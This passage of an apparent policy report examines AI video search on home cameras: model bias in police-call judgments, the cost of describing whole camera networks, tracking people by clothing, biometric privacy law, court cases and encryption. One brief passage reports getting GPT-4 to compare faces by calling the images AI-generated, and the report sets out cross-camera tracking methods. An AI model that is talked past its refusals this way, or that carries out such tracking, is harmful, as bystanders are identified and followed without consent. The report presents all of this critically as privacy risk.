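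The simpler comparison in the table gives a different result for Gemini. When a crime was on screen, Gemini recommended calling the police significantly more often in mostly white areas. When there was no crime, no model differed significantly between the two kinds of area. The regression result therefore depends partly on the adjustments, and the share of white residents is hard to separate from income and house prices. The study is good evidence that something about a neighbourhood's appearance affected the answers, but weaker evidence that the models were consistently harsher on one group.

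Phrases such as "casing the property" were also more typical of Gemini's responses to clips from areas where most residents were not white, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more in mostly white areas. Jain and colleagues also cite a study by Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in which models describing artificial crime-related images were more likely to invent weapons when the picture showed a Black man. Such bias could affect a search product even if nobody asks it about the police. If the product stores a description of one man as "lurking" and another as "waiting", a later search for suspicious people will find only the first.

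No human baseline exists for these clips. Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that residents would call the police for 40 percent of harmless visits, but they did not test this. Owners had also found these clips worth posting, so ordinary clips would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

Even so, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Suppose one clip in 1,000 shows a crime, and a system flags 40 percent of those clips and 12 percent of the rest, roughly GPT-4's rates. Out of 100,000 clips, it would flag 40 of the 100 that show a crime and nearly 12,000 others, so only about one alert in 300 would involve a crime.

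Newer models analyze video much better. Google's documentation describes a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a long recording to inspect and raises the frame rate where it needs more detail. Google reports about 7 percent higher quality on long videos than with fixed sampling. Better perception should reduce errors such as missing a theft, but it may not settle when a stranger at a door warrants a police visit, because people disagree about that too. A more capable model could also pick up more clues about the neighbourhood.

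Home camera owners mostly have to rely on their own experience to judge how well video search works. A reviewer who tried Ring's search for several days was impressed by its accuracy, according to Tom's Guide's *I just tried Ring's new AI Smart Video Search feature*. Ring's help page lists the subjects that search handles best, including people, vehicles, packages and animals, but gives no error rates.

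### What it costs to describe a whole network

A company that wanted a searchable description of everything its cameras recorded could now afford it. Take a network of 10 million cameras, each recording 20 clips of 20 seconds a day. That is 4 billion seconds of video. At Gemini's default of 100 tokens a second, a model would have to read 400 billion tokens. The 2026 price list from Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models:

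10,000,000 cameras × 20 clips × 20 seconds × 100 tokens × $0.30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $120,000 a day

Writing the descriptions costs extra. At 30 tokens each, 200 million descriptions come to 6 billion tokens, or $15,000 at $2.50 per million.

| Model and setting | Reading the video | Writing descriptions | Cost per camera per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, delayed processing at half price | $60,000 | $7,500 | 0.7 cents |
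| Flash-Lite, standard | $120,000 | $15,000 | 1.4 cents |
| Flash-Lite, high resolution | $360,000 | $15,000 | 3.8 cents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, price until December 31, 2026 | $300,000 | $22,500 | 3.2 cents |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, price from January 1, 2027 | $600,000 | $45,000 | 6.5 cents |

The standard Flash-Lite setting costs about $5 per camera per year. These are retail prices, and a company running its own models might pay more or less. The largest uncertainty is how much the model reasons before it answers, because Google bills that reasoning as output. An extra 300 tokens of reasoning per clip would add $150,000 a day to the standard Flash-Lite bill.

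People would need 1.1 million hours to watch each day's 4 billion seconds of video. At $15 an hour, the rate Jain and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost about $17 million a day, more than 120 times as much as the standard Flash-Lite setting.

Describing every clip from 1,000 cameras in one town would cost about $13.50 a day, so price would not stop a police department or neighbourhood association that had access to the video.

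Once the descriptions exist, a model can answer a new question by reading all 200 million of one day's descriptions for $1,800, about a seventieth of the cost of processing the video. Searching stored embeddings would probably cost less.

Continuous recording costs more to describe, because a camera that films all day produces 86,400 seconds of video instead of 400. At the Flash-Lite rate, a full day would cost about $2.60. Google's newer mode for long video would reduce that. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that cost fell 66 percent in a case where input tokens fell 88 percent. A similar saving would bring a full day's video below $1.

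At these prices, companies could also easily check their models for bias. Repeating the Jain experiment on Flash-Lite, with all 928 clips, both questions and three runs, would cost less than $15.

### Standing queries

Until now, police have mostly used home cameras to investigate events they already knew about, looking for video after identifying a crime, a place and a time. Cheap descriptions of video make standing queries possible, in which someone describes a kind of person or activity in advance and software checks every new clip for a match.

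Fire Watch already works this way, looking for flames and smoke once a Watch Duty report triggers it. Ring's planned alerts for unusual events would run all the time, though only for one household. Neither threatens bystanders' freedom in itself, but the same method would work with other targets. Someone could search for people carrying placards, more than ten people outside a house, or women in headscarves entering a particular building. The people found might have done nothing wrong, so an accurate search could do more harm than an inaccurate one.

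Amazon's intentions are uncertain. Siminoff suggested in a leaked email that Search Party would expand beyond finding dogs, and Jain and colleagues point to Amazon patent filings for a database of "suspicious persons" identified by running face recognition on Ring video. But companies file many patents they never use, and Ring sells no product that searches for a person across several households' cameras.

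To turn Search Party into a tool for finding people, Ring would have to allow people as targets and send matches to whoever was searching instead of to each camera's owner. If Ring only allowed people as targets, owners could still refuse to share, though some would surely agree to help find a man who "looks suspicious". If it made both changes, police would no longer need the owners' consent for each clip.

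Filters on what people can type offer some protection. Ring says it moderates searches to block offensive or harmful ones, and that searches containing discriminatory language or "specific people or characteristics" may return nothing. But people can get around word filters by using innocent phrases. Someone looking for undocumented workers could search for men with tools waiting by the road at 6 a.m. Models' built-in refusals are also unreliable. GPT-4 refused the police question for most of the 928 clips but answered it for 257. Jain and colleagues cite another team that got GPT-4 to compare faces by telling it that the pictures were AI-generated.

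As with face searches, false matches would limit standing queries mainly when the queries run nationwide. If the software wrongly matched one clip in 1,000, a network with 200 million clips a day would produce 200,000 false matches daily. The same error rate would produce 20 a day across 1,000 cameras in one town, and one officer could check those in a few minutes.

### Following someone without a faceprint

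Software can also use a description to follow one person from camera to camera. Search Party already does this with dogs, comparing a dog's appearance with recordings from different households. Software could follow a person in the same way by their coat, bag, build and way of walking, without computing a faceprint. Google's software recognizes people by their clothing, but only within one home.

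Appearance alone identifies people poorly. Suppose "red coat and grey backpack" fits one passer-by in 500. If 500 doorbells each record 20 passers-by a day, a search of that day's 10,000 sightings will return about 20 chance matches.

Time and place remove most of them. Once a camera has recorded the person, the search only has to cover the next few minutes on the nearest cameras. Ten nearby doorbells would record about 200 passers-by a day, or roughly one every five minutes over 16 waking hours. So when the software looks for the red coat's next appearance, it will typically see one other person, and the chance that this person also fits is about 1 in 500. The chance of at least one such confusion over a walk with 20 steps like this is:

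1 − (499 ÷ 500)²⁰ ≈ 4%

A vaguer description works much worse. If "dark coat" fits one person in 20, the chance of at least one mistaken match on the same walk is about 64 percent.

This calculation assumes that people dress independently of one another, which is wrong near a school or a football ground, or for couriers in uniform. It also assumes that the cameras cover the route. Doorbells often miss people on the far pavement, infrared night pictures show no colour, and the method loses track of someone who takes off a coat. It would therefore work best for a single outing by day in a street with many cameras.

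Such a trail can still lead to a name. It gives an address if it ends at a front door, and it may give a number plate if it ends at a car. Detectives in the Brown University case got their suspect's name from a rental company after connecting a man on foot with a car. An address would also tell a searcher where to start looking the next morning, even if the person had changed clothes.

Placards and other writing are harder to search. On a 1080p camera with a 140-degree view, letters 10 centimetres tall would be about 9 pixels high from 9 metres away. That is close to the limit of legibility, and some systems shrink the frames before passing them to a model. A model could probably detect that a group was carrying signs without being able to read them.

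Ring does not offer Video Search on devices that store video locally or, because of state law, in Illinois. The feature may also miss small or fast-moving objects. Neither search nor video descriptions work with end-to-end encryption, because Ring's servers have to decrypt a clip before a model can process it.

Ring's new default encryption leaves both features working. According to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), the company can use its copies of the keys for features that are active on an account, but deletes those copies after 24 hours. After that, it can process an old clip only if the owner's app supplies the key. This limit applies to the keys for video, not to descriptions or embeddings that Ring computes on the first day. If Ring keeps those in a form it can read, it could still search them after deleting its key to the clip.

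## Comparisons between places with different laws

A Ring doorbell owner in Chicago can't use Familiar Faces or typed video search, because Ring withholds both in Illinois. An owner in Milwaukee can use them on the same device, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference. Few other legal limits on home cameras can be compared this cleanly. For the rest, the useful questions are what the law forbids, whether a company or police force changed its conduct, and whether the change lasted.

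### Where companies switch face recognition off

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas, Portland (Oregon) or Quebec, and gives "specific legislation" as the reason. Google withholds the Nest equivalent only in Illinois, also because of state legislation, according to its *Troubleshoot familiar face detection*. A customer of Wyze, another camera brand, reported that Wyze has the same four exclusions as Ring in *Friendly Faces*, a thread on Wyze's forum.

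Three of the four places on Ring's list are American, and about 13 percent of Americans live in them. The table compares all four with four states that also protect face data but where both companies sell the feature.

| Place | Main rule on faceprints | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Ring | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Written notice and consent first | Anyone whose faceprint a company took | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if reckless or deliberate | Off | Off |
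| Texas | Notice and consent before commercial use | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation | Off | On |
| Portland | No private use in places open to the public | Anyone harmed | Actual damages or $1,000 a day | Off | On |
| Quebec | Express consent, and notice to the regulator | Regulator and individuals | Up to C$25 million or 4% of turnover | Off | On |
| Washington | Consent, under laws of 2017 and 2023 | Attorney general; individuals under the 2023 law | Actual damages, with limited extra | On | On |
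| Virginia | Consent, but not for data generated from video | Attorney general | Up to $7,500 per violation | On | On |
| Colorado | Consent | Attorney general and district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation | On | On |
| Maryland | Only if strictly necessary for what the consumer requested | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation | On | On |

Illinois's law has had the most effect because ordinary people can enforce it. The Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a business to publish a policy on face geometry and get written consent before collecting it, according to a Techlicious article about a $32.5 billion claim against Apple over its Photos app. That claim would cover 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In a 2023 case about Alexa, Amazon's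 voice assistant, a federal court in Illinois let the claims proceed and stressed how specific a company's notice must be, according to Maatman and Zmick in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon “Alexa” Privacy Class Action To Proceed*.

BIPA has also changed what companies do outside Illinois. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case and shut down the tool that scanned faces in users' photos, according to EFF (2025). Its parent company, Meta, brought face recognition back in 2024 for narrower purposes, such as catching advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. In 2022 Clearview AI settled a BIPA suit by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide and to stop serving Illinois police until 2027.

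Illinois lawmakers cut the possible damages in August 2024. Until then, each scan could count as a separate violation, so a courier scanned 300 times by one doorbell might have claimed damages 300 times. Now she can recover only once, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases. Ring still excluded Illinois when it launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, which makes sense because claims from a million bystanders at $1,000 each would still total $1 billion. Google has kept its Nest face recognition feature out of Illinois since at least 2018.

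Texas shows that enforcement matters more than the wording of a law. Its biometric privacy statute dates from 2009, but no attorney general used it until 2022. Meta then paid $1.4 billion, and in May 2025 Google paid $1.375 billion to settle claims that included Nest cameras capturing the faces of people who didn't use its products. Five months later, Ring said it would not offer its face recognition feature in Texas. Google still sells Nest's version there and told reporters that the settlement required no new product changes. 9to5Google reports that in Texas and Illinois, Google withholds a photo-editing tool that relies on face data. Google hasn't explained why it treats the two products differently.

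Ring goes beyond what the law requires by not offering face recognition in Portland. The city bans private face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops, a lawyer told Reader's Digest, and its definition of those places leaves out private homes. But a shop owner can install a Ring camera, and Ring loses little by excluding one city. Google does offer face recognition there.

### Why other consent laws got no exclusion

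EFF counted at least 16 states that had recently passed general privacy laws, which often require companies to get consent for sensitive data such as faceprints. It says these laws have little effect because they contain loopholes and only state regulators can enforce them, which it attributes partly to Amazon's lobbyists. Only state regulators can enforce Virginia's law, and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from a video recording. That exclusion may well exempt a doorbell's faceprints.

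Washington, Amazon's home state, complicates this explanation. Its 2017 law has a similar gap for video, and the state has never enforced that law. But its 2023 law covers biometric data and lets individuals sue, and Ring still sells Familiar Faces there. One likely reason is that the 2023 law sets no fixed damages for each person scanned and requires plaintiffs to prove an injury to their business or property, which would be hard for a courier whose face was scanned.

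Maryland's rule is stricter as written than Illinois's. EFF says it essentially bars companies from collecting bystanders' biometric data, because a passer-by hasn't requested anything from Ring. If the attorney general won a large case, Ring might well add Maryland to its list, as it did with Texas. This prediction rests on one example, because neither company has explained how it chooses. When EFF asked about Washington, the other consent states and Europe, Amazon replied only that customers are expected to follow the law.

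### Asking bystanders for consent

Amazon leaves notice and consent to the camera's owner. Ring advises owners to notify the people whose faces they save, and warns that some laws require explicit consent from visitors before the owner turns on face recognition. An owner could ask a sister or a babysitter in advance, but not whichever courier happens to deliver a package. Google tells owners to get permission, where the law requires it, before they save a face, but by then the camera has already scanned the face to check whether it matches a saved one.

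A sign at the gate would warn visitors, but it wouldn't satisfy Illinois law, which requires a company to get a written release. EFF argues that owners' duties don't replace Amazon's, because Amazon itself collects, processes and stores the data. If courts agree, the warnings in the app won't protect Amazon.

Bystanders who want their data deleted face a similar problem. Amazon says drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). If 15 percent of those homes have a Ring doorbell, a driver passes about 22 of the doorbells a day. She can't see which ones have Familiar Faces on, so she would have to ask all 22 owners, then do the same on a new route the next day.

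Even if one owner deletes the courier's profile, she might be back in the library within a week. According to Ring's help page, deleting a profile doesn't stop the camera from detecting the person again, and anyone who reappears is added back to the library as a New Face. The courier would have to repeat her request after every delivery. A single opt-out with Ring would spare her this, but Ring would need to keep her faceprint to recognise and ignore her. Ring could avoid keeping it by discarding every face that doesn't match a saved one, though owners would then lose the list of recent strangers to name.

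After the Super Bowl advertisement, Senator Markey (2026) cited these gaps when he asked Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces. Amazon has kept the feature.

### Lawsuits against Amazon and Google

The plaintiffs in the current cases are bystanders from states without a law like BIPA. Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, filed the first on June 1, 2026, in federal court in Seattle. He says that Ring collected his face data when he visited friends and relatives, and he wants to represent everyone in the United States in the same position. Because Virginia has no law like BIPA, the *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026) complaint relies on broader laws. It combines Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime statutes, a law against using someone's picture for trade without written consent, and the common-law claim of intrusion upon seclusion, which covers highly offensive intrusions into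 private life.

None of these claims fits neatly. A visitor hasn't bought anything from Ring, so it may be hard to call him its consumer. The computer crime claim depends on somebody examining personal information without authority, but here software examined it at an owner's request. Intrusion upon seclusion is probably the strongest claim, but people expect to be seen on a front porch. Sigwalt answers that they don't expect to be measured and recognised. His lawyers also argue that the exclusions show Ring could follow biometric privacy rules everywhere and chooses not to. Amazon can reply that it follows those rules where they exist.

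The plaintiffs had filed an amended complaint by June 8, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). Hagens Berman, a law firm on the case, now lists the case under the same number as *Ortega v. Amazon*. In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and cannot use general state laws to bring biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise, according to Kimery's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (2026).

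Google faces a similar group of cases. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila in San Jose combined three of them on September 4, 2026, as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*. The plaintiffs are eight Virginians and two Californians, none of whom is suing as a Nest customer. They allege that the cameras also scan children and that Google doesn't disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. Their joint complaint was due on October 19 and Google's response on December 1. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) describes another Virginia case, *Morgan v. Google*, which is not one of the three.

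Both companies say publicly that they protect the data and that it stays on the device, according to a CNET report that SmarterArticles summarises. The data does stay on the device with newer Nest cameras, but not with Ring's. Storing data on the device also doesn't address the plaintiffs' main complaint that nobody asked their permission.

Amazon's first argument may be the hardest to overcome, because a plaintiff needs some evidence that a particular camera scanned them, and only the company and the camera's owner can check. The Google plaintiffs say they can't identify the devices with certainty because Google built the system that way. A friend who owns the camera could find the plaintiff in the app's library, so lawyers may do better with plaintiffs whose friends or relatives own the cameras. The outcome also matters to Apple, which announced cameras with a similar feature in October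 2026. No judge has yet decided whether recognising a bystander's face at a front door is lawful under these general laws.

### The Federal Trade Commission's order against Ring

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has won more from Ring than any private plaintiff, but this has mainly benefited Ring's customers. Its 2023 complaint alleged that staff, including hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, had access to customers' videos. In 2017 one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, some of them in bedrooms and bathrooms. This went on for months before a colleague reported it. Ring limited staff access in stages. By February 2019 most employees needed the customer's consent, so the company had fixed much of the problem four years before it settled.

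The settlement still added duties that Ring cannot drop when its policies change, and they last 20 years, until 2043. Ring must run a privacy and security programme with controls on staff viewing, pay for outside assessments every two years, and report certain incidents to the FTC. It also had to delete face data from before 2018 and any algorithms it had derived from videos that staff reviewed unlawfully. Breaching the order can bring further penalties, so the order has more force than the promises Ring made to its New York University auditors.

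The FTC sent about $5.6 million of Ring's $5.8 million settlement to 117,044 customers in 2024, or roughly $48 each. The settlement did not ban face recognition, and Ring launched its face recognition feature, Familiar Faces, two and a half years after the settlement. Bystanders gained some protection from being watched by Ring staff, but no right to refuse recording or have a clip deleted.

### Search warrants and volunteered video

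The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's private property or records. The amendment doesn't restrict homeowners who film the street, and they can give police their own recordings. The person in the clip usually can't object, because courts have long held that people have little expectation of privacy in what they do openly in public. A detective can therefore accept a doorbell clip without a warrant, even if it shows a neighbour's visitors.

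This reasoning has a limit, since a private person who searches on police orders can count as a government agent. An owner who sends police one clip after a burglary is well within the rules. The law is less clear if police supply the camera, choose where it points and require the owner to share footage. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to free doorbell schemes.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining seven or more days of a person's phone location records is a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though a phone company holds them. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's records without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the decision did not call into question "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras".

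*Chatrie v. United States* extended the protection on June 29, 2026, to a few hours of location data, whereas *Carpenter* had covered days or months of records (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). After a bank robbery in Virginia, police got the data from Google with a geofence warrant, which asks a company for every phone near a place at a certain time. The court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The court left the lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Google had already begun moving location histories onto users' phones in 2023 so that it could no longer answer such requests.

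*Chatrie* changes little for home cameras today. Ring already requires a warrant for video, and the ruling doesn't stop an owner from volunteering a clip. Its reasoning also concerns people's own phone records, whereas a bystander filmed by a Ring camera has no account with Ring.

If police ever search many doorbells for one person, the result would be a list of places and times much like phone location data. A defendant could cite a 2021 federal appeals ruling against Baltimore, where planes had photographed most of the city so that police could trace people's movements. Prosecutors could cite Chief Justice Roberts's statement in *Carpenter v. United States* that the decision did not call security cameras into question. They could also cite *United States v. Tuggle*, a 2021 appeals ruling that allowed police to film the outside of an Illinois man's home for about 18 months without a warrant.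 The Baltimore ruling seems the closer comparison because it depended on linking many images into a record of movement, while the *Tuggle* cameras watched one house.

### Illinois's household privacy law

Illinois also has the Protecting Household Privacy Act, which took effect in 2022. It bars police from obtaining household electronic data from a company without a warrant, except in emergencies or with the consent of the device's owner. The act covers devices intended mainly for use within a household, which it defines to include the area immediately around the dwelling, so it probably covers video doorbells.

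It is less clear whether the law protects video of a passer-by. The law defines the data it covers as information or input that a person provides to the device, and somebody walking past doesn't knowingly provide anything. Courts don't appear to have resolved this. An owner who types a search or speaks to the camera has a stronger claim than the neighbour it films.

The Illinois Protecting Household Privacy Act would do little to restrict police, because they can get footage with the owner's consent instead of a warrant. Officers in Illinois can use Ring's Community Requests or knock on doors, as they do elsewhere. The Act's main benefit would be to stop Ring from relaxing its own warrant rule in Illinois and to hold other manufacturers to the same requirement. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act doesn't restrict police either, because it exempts state and local government. Illinois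 therefore has the strongest limits on how Ring can use facial data, but weak limits on what police can do with video that owners volunteer.

### City ordinances and how police got round them

About two dozen American cities and counties require police to get approval from elected officials before acquiring surveillance technology, and often to publish a policy and annual reports. These ordinances apply to technology an agency buys, borrows or uses under an agreement, but they rarely cover a clip that a resident emails to an officer.

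San Francisco passed one of the best-known surveillance ordinances in 2019, which banned city departments from using face recognition. During the protests of 2020, its police had live access for about a week to more than 300 cameras run by a downtown business district. Activists sued, and a judge ruled for the city in 2022 because police had used the network before the ordinance took effect. The ordinance also forced a public decision about police use of private cameras, and that September the city's Board of Supervisors voted to let police watch them live for up to 24 hours at a time in certain cases. In March 2024 voters loosened the ordinance further, allowing police to try new technology for up to a year before seeking approval.

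Some police officers have also got around bans on face recognition by asking other agencies to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had done this at least five times since the city's ban, and that officers in Austin, Texas, had done it at least 13 times. That is far fewer than the thousands of searches some police forces run, so the bans probably reduced use a great deal. But these are minimum counts, and police had little reason to publicise the requests.

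New Orleans is a more serious failure and a closer match for home cameras. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, runs a large network of cameras that residents and businesses host on their property. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that more than 200 of them had been scanning faces in real time and sending alerts to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed face recognition only for finding specific suspects in serious cases, and required police to report its use to the city council, but they had not reported these alerts. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, about two years after they began, while the newspaper was investigating. EFF cites New Orleans as proof that mass surveillance through face recognition is not far-fetched. Officials outside the police could not enforce the ordinance while they didn't know about the alerts.

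### Home cameras under European law

European law applies to the camera's owner as well as the company. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after attacks on his house. It also filmed the public path and the entrance to the house opposite. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, the footage helped police identify two suspects, and one of them complained. In *Ryneš* (2014), the European Union's highest court ruled that a camera covering public space is not a "purely personal or household" activity, so data protection law applied to him. The court did not ban the camera, and noted that protecting his property and family could count in his favour.

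Owners in the EU whose cameras film the street must tell people about the recording, limit what they keep and answer requests to see or delete footage. Britain kept the same rules after leaving the EU. A courier in Britain or the EU must still ask each household to delete footage, as an American courier must, but the owner has a legal duty to respond, and the courier can complain to a regulator or go to court if the owner ignores it.

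In an Oxfordshire case in October 2021, Judge Clarke ruled that Jon Woodard had harassed his neighbour Mary Fairhurst and broken data protection law, but rejected her claim in nuisance. The judge accepted that Woodard's interest in protecting his home could justify his doorbell incidentally filming people walking past. But the audio recording was unlawful because the devices could pick up conversations far beyond the area he had any reason to monitor. A camera that filmed Fairhurst's parking space also went too far.

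The ruling affected only one household, because county court judgments do not bind other courts. Fairhurst had to sue a neighbour after she had moved out. Amazon kept audio recording on by default even after the ruling. Britain's data protection regulator writes to owners about complaints, but says it is unlikely to take enforcement action against people using cameras at home. Spain's regulator does fine them, often by a few hundred euros, when a private camera covers too much of the street or a neighbour's property. These fines are evidence that a regulator can enforce the *Ryneš* rule, but the Spanish regulator depends on complaints, and most bystanders never make one.

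Consumer cameras are more widely available in Europe than their face recognition features. Google offers its version only in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. It probably leaves out the EU and Britain because data protection law there generally requires explicit consent to identify someone by their face. But according to Sigwalt's complaint, which cites a technology news report, Ring launched Familiar Faces in Britain in April 2026. Ring's help page lists only the United States and Canada, though the page may describe only the American service. If the complaint is right, Google and Ring have made opposite choices under the same British law, as they did in Texas.

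### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with police. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using face recognition to identify people remotely in public in real time, with exceptions for finding missing people or victims of certain crimes, stopping an imminent attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. The Act also bans building face recognition databases by scraping images untargeted from the internet or CCTV footage. That rule might stop a company from turning many households' doorbell clips into one index of faces, although lawmakers had companies like Clearview in mind. A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

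The Act is less strict about the searches that police are most likely to run on a doorbell clip. Its ban on police use of face recognition covers only real-time searches, so it doesn't apply to an officer who puts a still into the software the next day. Separate rules require approval for many such searches when police are looking for a suspect, but they were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The police ban also doesn't cover a neighbour who switches on face recognition at home.

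Early evidence on enforcement is discouraging. In March 2025, weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that prohibited Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify attendees. Legal experts argued that this broke the Act, because attending a march is not a serious crime. The EU did not stop the law before the Budapest march in June. The march drew a very large crowd anyway, and police later said they would not fine participants.

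Europe's older data protection rules have also been hard to enforce against companies based outside Europe. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have imposed more than €90 million in penalties on Clearview AI for collecting images of people's faces without consent. When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said the company did not seem to have changed its behaviour after the earlier fines. The regulator also said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable.

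## Security reviews of technical limits

Legal limits on home cameras work only when somebody enforces them. Technical limits can work without a regulator, because a company can't hand over video it can't read, and nobody can misuse a scene the camera never filmed. But each technical limit stops only some of the people who might misuse a clip, and it rarely stops the camera's owner.

### Ring's new default encryption

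Until 2026, Ring kept the keys to stored clips unless the owner had chosen end-to-end encryption, an option since 2021, so by default its servers could open them. In September 2026 it began moving customers to Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which will become the default once every customer has it. Ring describes the steps in its white paper:

1. The camera makes a new key every five minutes and encrypts each frame of video with it before sending the frame.
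2. The owner's phones and Ring's servers can both work out the same keys. Ring's copy of the underlying secret sits in an enclave, a sealed part of Amazon's cloud that staff can't log in to.
3. When a feature such as Video Search needs a clip, the enclave releases that clip's key to the server running the feature, which decrypts and analyses the video.
4. Once a key is 24 hours old, the enclave overwrites the secret behind it using a one-way function, a calculation that nobody can run backwards. Ring keeps no backup.

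The owner's devices keep their keys, so the owner can watch a clip for as long as Ring stores it.

TAKE should mainly affect warrants. Ring told Gizmodo that for cameras with TAKE, it would give police account information and encrypted files (*Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*). In the first half of 2023, Ring handed over video in more than 800 cases. If every camera had used TAKE, police would have needed a key from the owner to open those files.

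Ring's servers can decrypt a clip during its first day, but Ring makes no exception for that period. The enclave releases keys only to software that Ring has approved, and Ring could approve different software. Whether a court could order Ring to do so is an open question. In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it.

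TAKE also does little to stop searches of new video. A standing query, which checks every clip as it arrives, would run well within the 24 hours. Ring also briefly regains access to an old clip when the owner plays it, because the owner's app sends the key back so that Ring's servers can adjust the picture quality. Older cameras can't encrypt video this way themselves, so Ring's servers apply the extra encryption when the video arrives.

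Privacy groups disagree about how much TAKE achieves. In *Cold TAKE*, written for EFF, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) say it may add a "speed bump" but falls well short of the privacy people should demand. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urged owners to switch off their cameras at Halloween, calls it "a big security improvement". Both can be right, because Fight for the Future compares TAKE with Ring's old system, while EFF compares it with what a camera company could offer. Neither group can check that Ring deletes the keys. PPC Land notes that in its announcement Ring named no outside body that has verified the deletion and gave no date for finishing the rollout.

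### End-to-end encryption and its price

When an owner turns on end-to-end encryption for a Ring camera, the app removes Ring's cloud from the group of devices that can work out the keys. Ring then stores clips it can't open, even on the first day. If the owner later turns the setting off, Ring can read new clips but still can't read those recorded while it was on.

End-to-end encryption prevents Ring's staff, police who serve a warrant on Ring, and hackers who break into Ring's servers from viewing footage. It also stops Familiar Faces from working, because Ring recognises faces on its servers. A courier is therefore best protected from Ring's face recognition at houses whose owners have chosen end-to-end encryption, but she can't ask for it or tell which houses use it.

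The owner also loses Video Search, Video Descriptions, alerts that depend on cloud analysis, and Shared Users, which gives relatives their own access. Live view, playback and continuous recording still work. According to Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, the previous version of the encryption also removed continuous recording, person detection, the seconds of video before a motion alert, and viewing on Amazon's Echo Show screens. Ring has since disabled that version.

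Ring's end-to-end encryption is off by default, and the company's white paper gives no figure for how many owners use it. The share is probably small. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* found that setup never mentions the difference between ordinary and end-to-end encryption. EFF has asked Ring to make end-to-end encryption the default.

Evidence from messaging apps suggests that end-to-end encryption holds up against legal demands. In 2016 a US grand jury demanded user records from Signal, an encrypted messaging service, but Signal could supply only the time an account was created and the date it last connected. No comparable case involving a Ring camera seems to be public.

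Ring would have more to hand over than Signal did, because it stores the time of each recording even when it can't open the video. The Mozilla reviewer notes that a BBC reporter's data request showed Ring had also logged doorbell presses and times when the user zoomed in on a clip. A list of when people came to a door can reveal a good deal. Ring won't release content on a subpoena, but its police guidelines class some "service usage information" as non-content. Ring hasn't said whether this category includes motion events.

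Outsiders have reviewed Ring's designs more than its software. EFF (2020) called for end-to-end encryption after Ring staff had spied on users and a leak had exposed the login details of 3,600 customers. A year later, EFF examined Ring's first end-to-end encryption design and found that an attacker would need either to join the temporary Wi-Fi network used during setup or to get the owner's passphrase. EFF had "high hopes" for the scheme if the software matched the document. Nobody appears to have published an audit testing whether the software matches the design, either for that version or for the 2026 one.

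Such an audit could examine some weak points in the new design. When an owner first turns on the encryption, Ring's servers supply the identities of the phones already signed in to the account. A malicious server could add its own device to that list. Owners can detect this by scanning QR codes between their phones, but few are likely to do so. On Android, the app can also save a recovery key to the owner's Google Drive. The white paper doesn't make clear whether Google can read that copy. If it can, police might get the key from Google and the encrypted file from Ring.

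Owners' phones are another weak point. In 2022 the security company Checkmarx disclosed a flaw in Ring's Android app that could have let a malicious app on the same phone reach the owner's recordings. Ring had already fixed the flaw by then. End-to-end encryption does not protect a clip on a phone that an attacker controls. Consumer Reports notes that it also doesn't stop police from serving a demand on the owner, and that it no longer protects a clip once the owner shares it.

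### Apple, Google and processing at home

Ring's trade-off comes from analysing video on its own servers, and a company can avoid part of it by running the analysis inside the home. Apple does this with HomeKit Secure Video, its software for other manufacturers' cameras. According to Apple's security guide, the camera sends its video to an Apple TV or HomePod speaker in the house, which looks for people, animals and vehicles. That device encrypts the clip and uploads it to iCloud, and Apple has no key to it. The device can also recognise faces, using the names in the owner's photo library.

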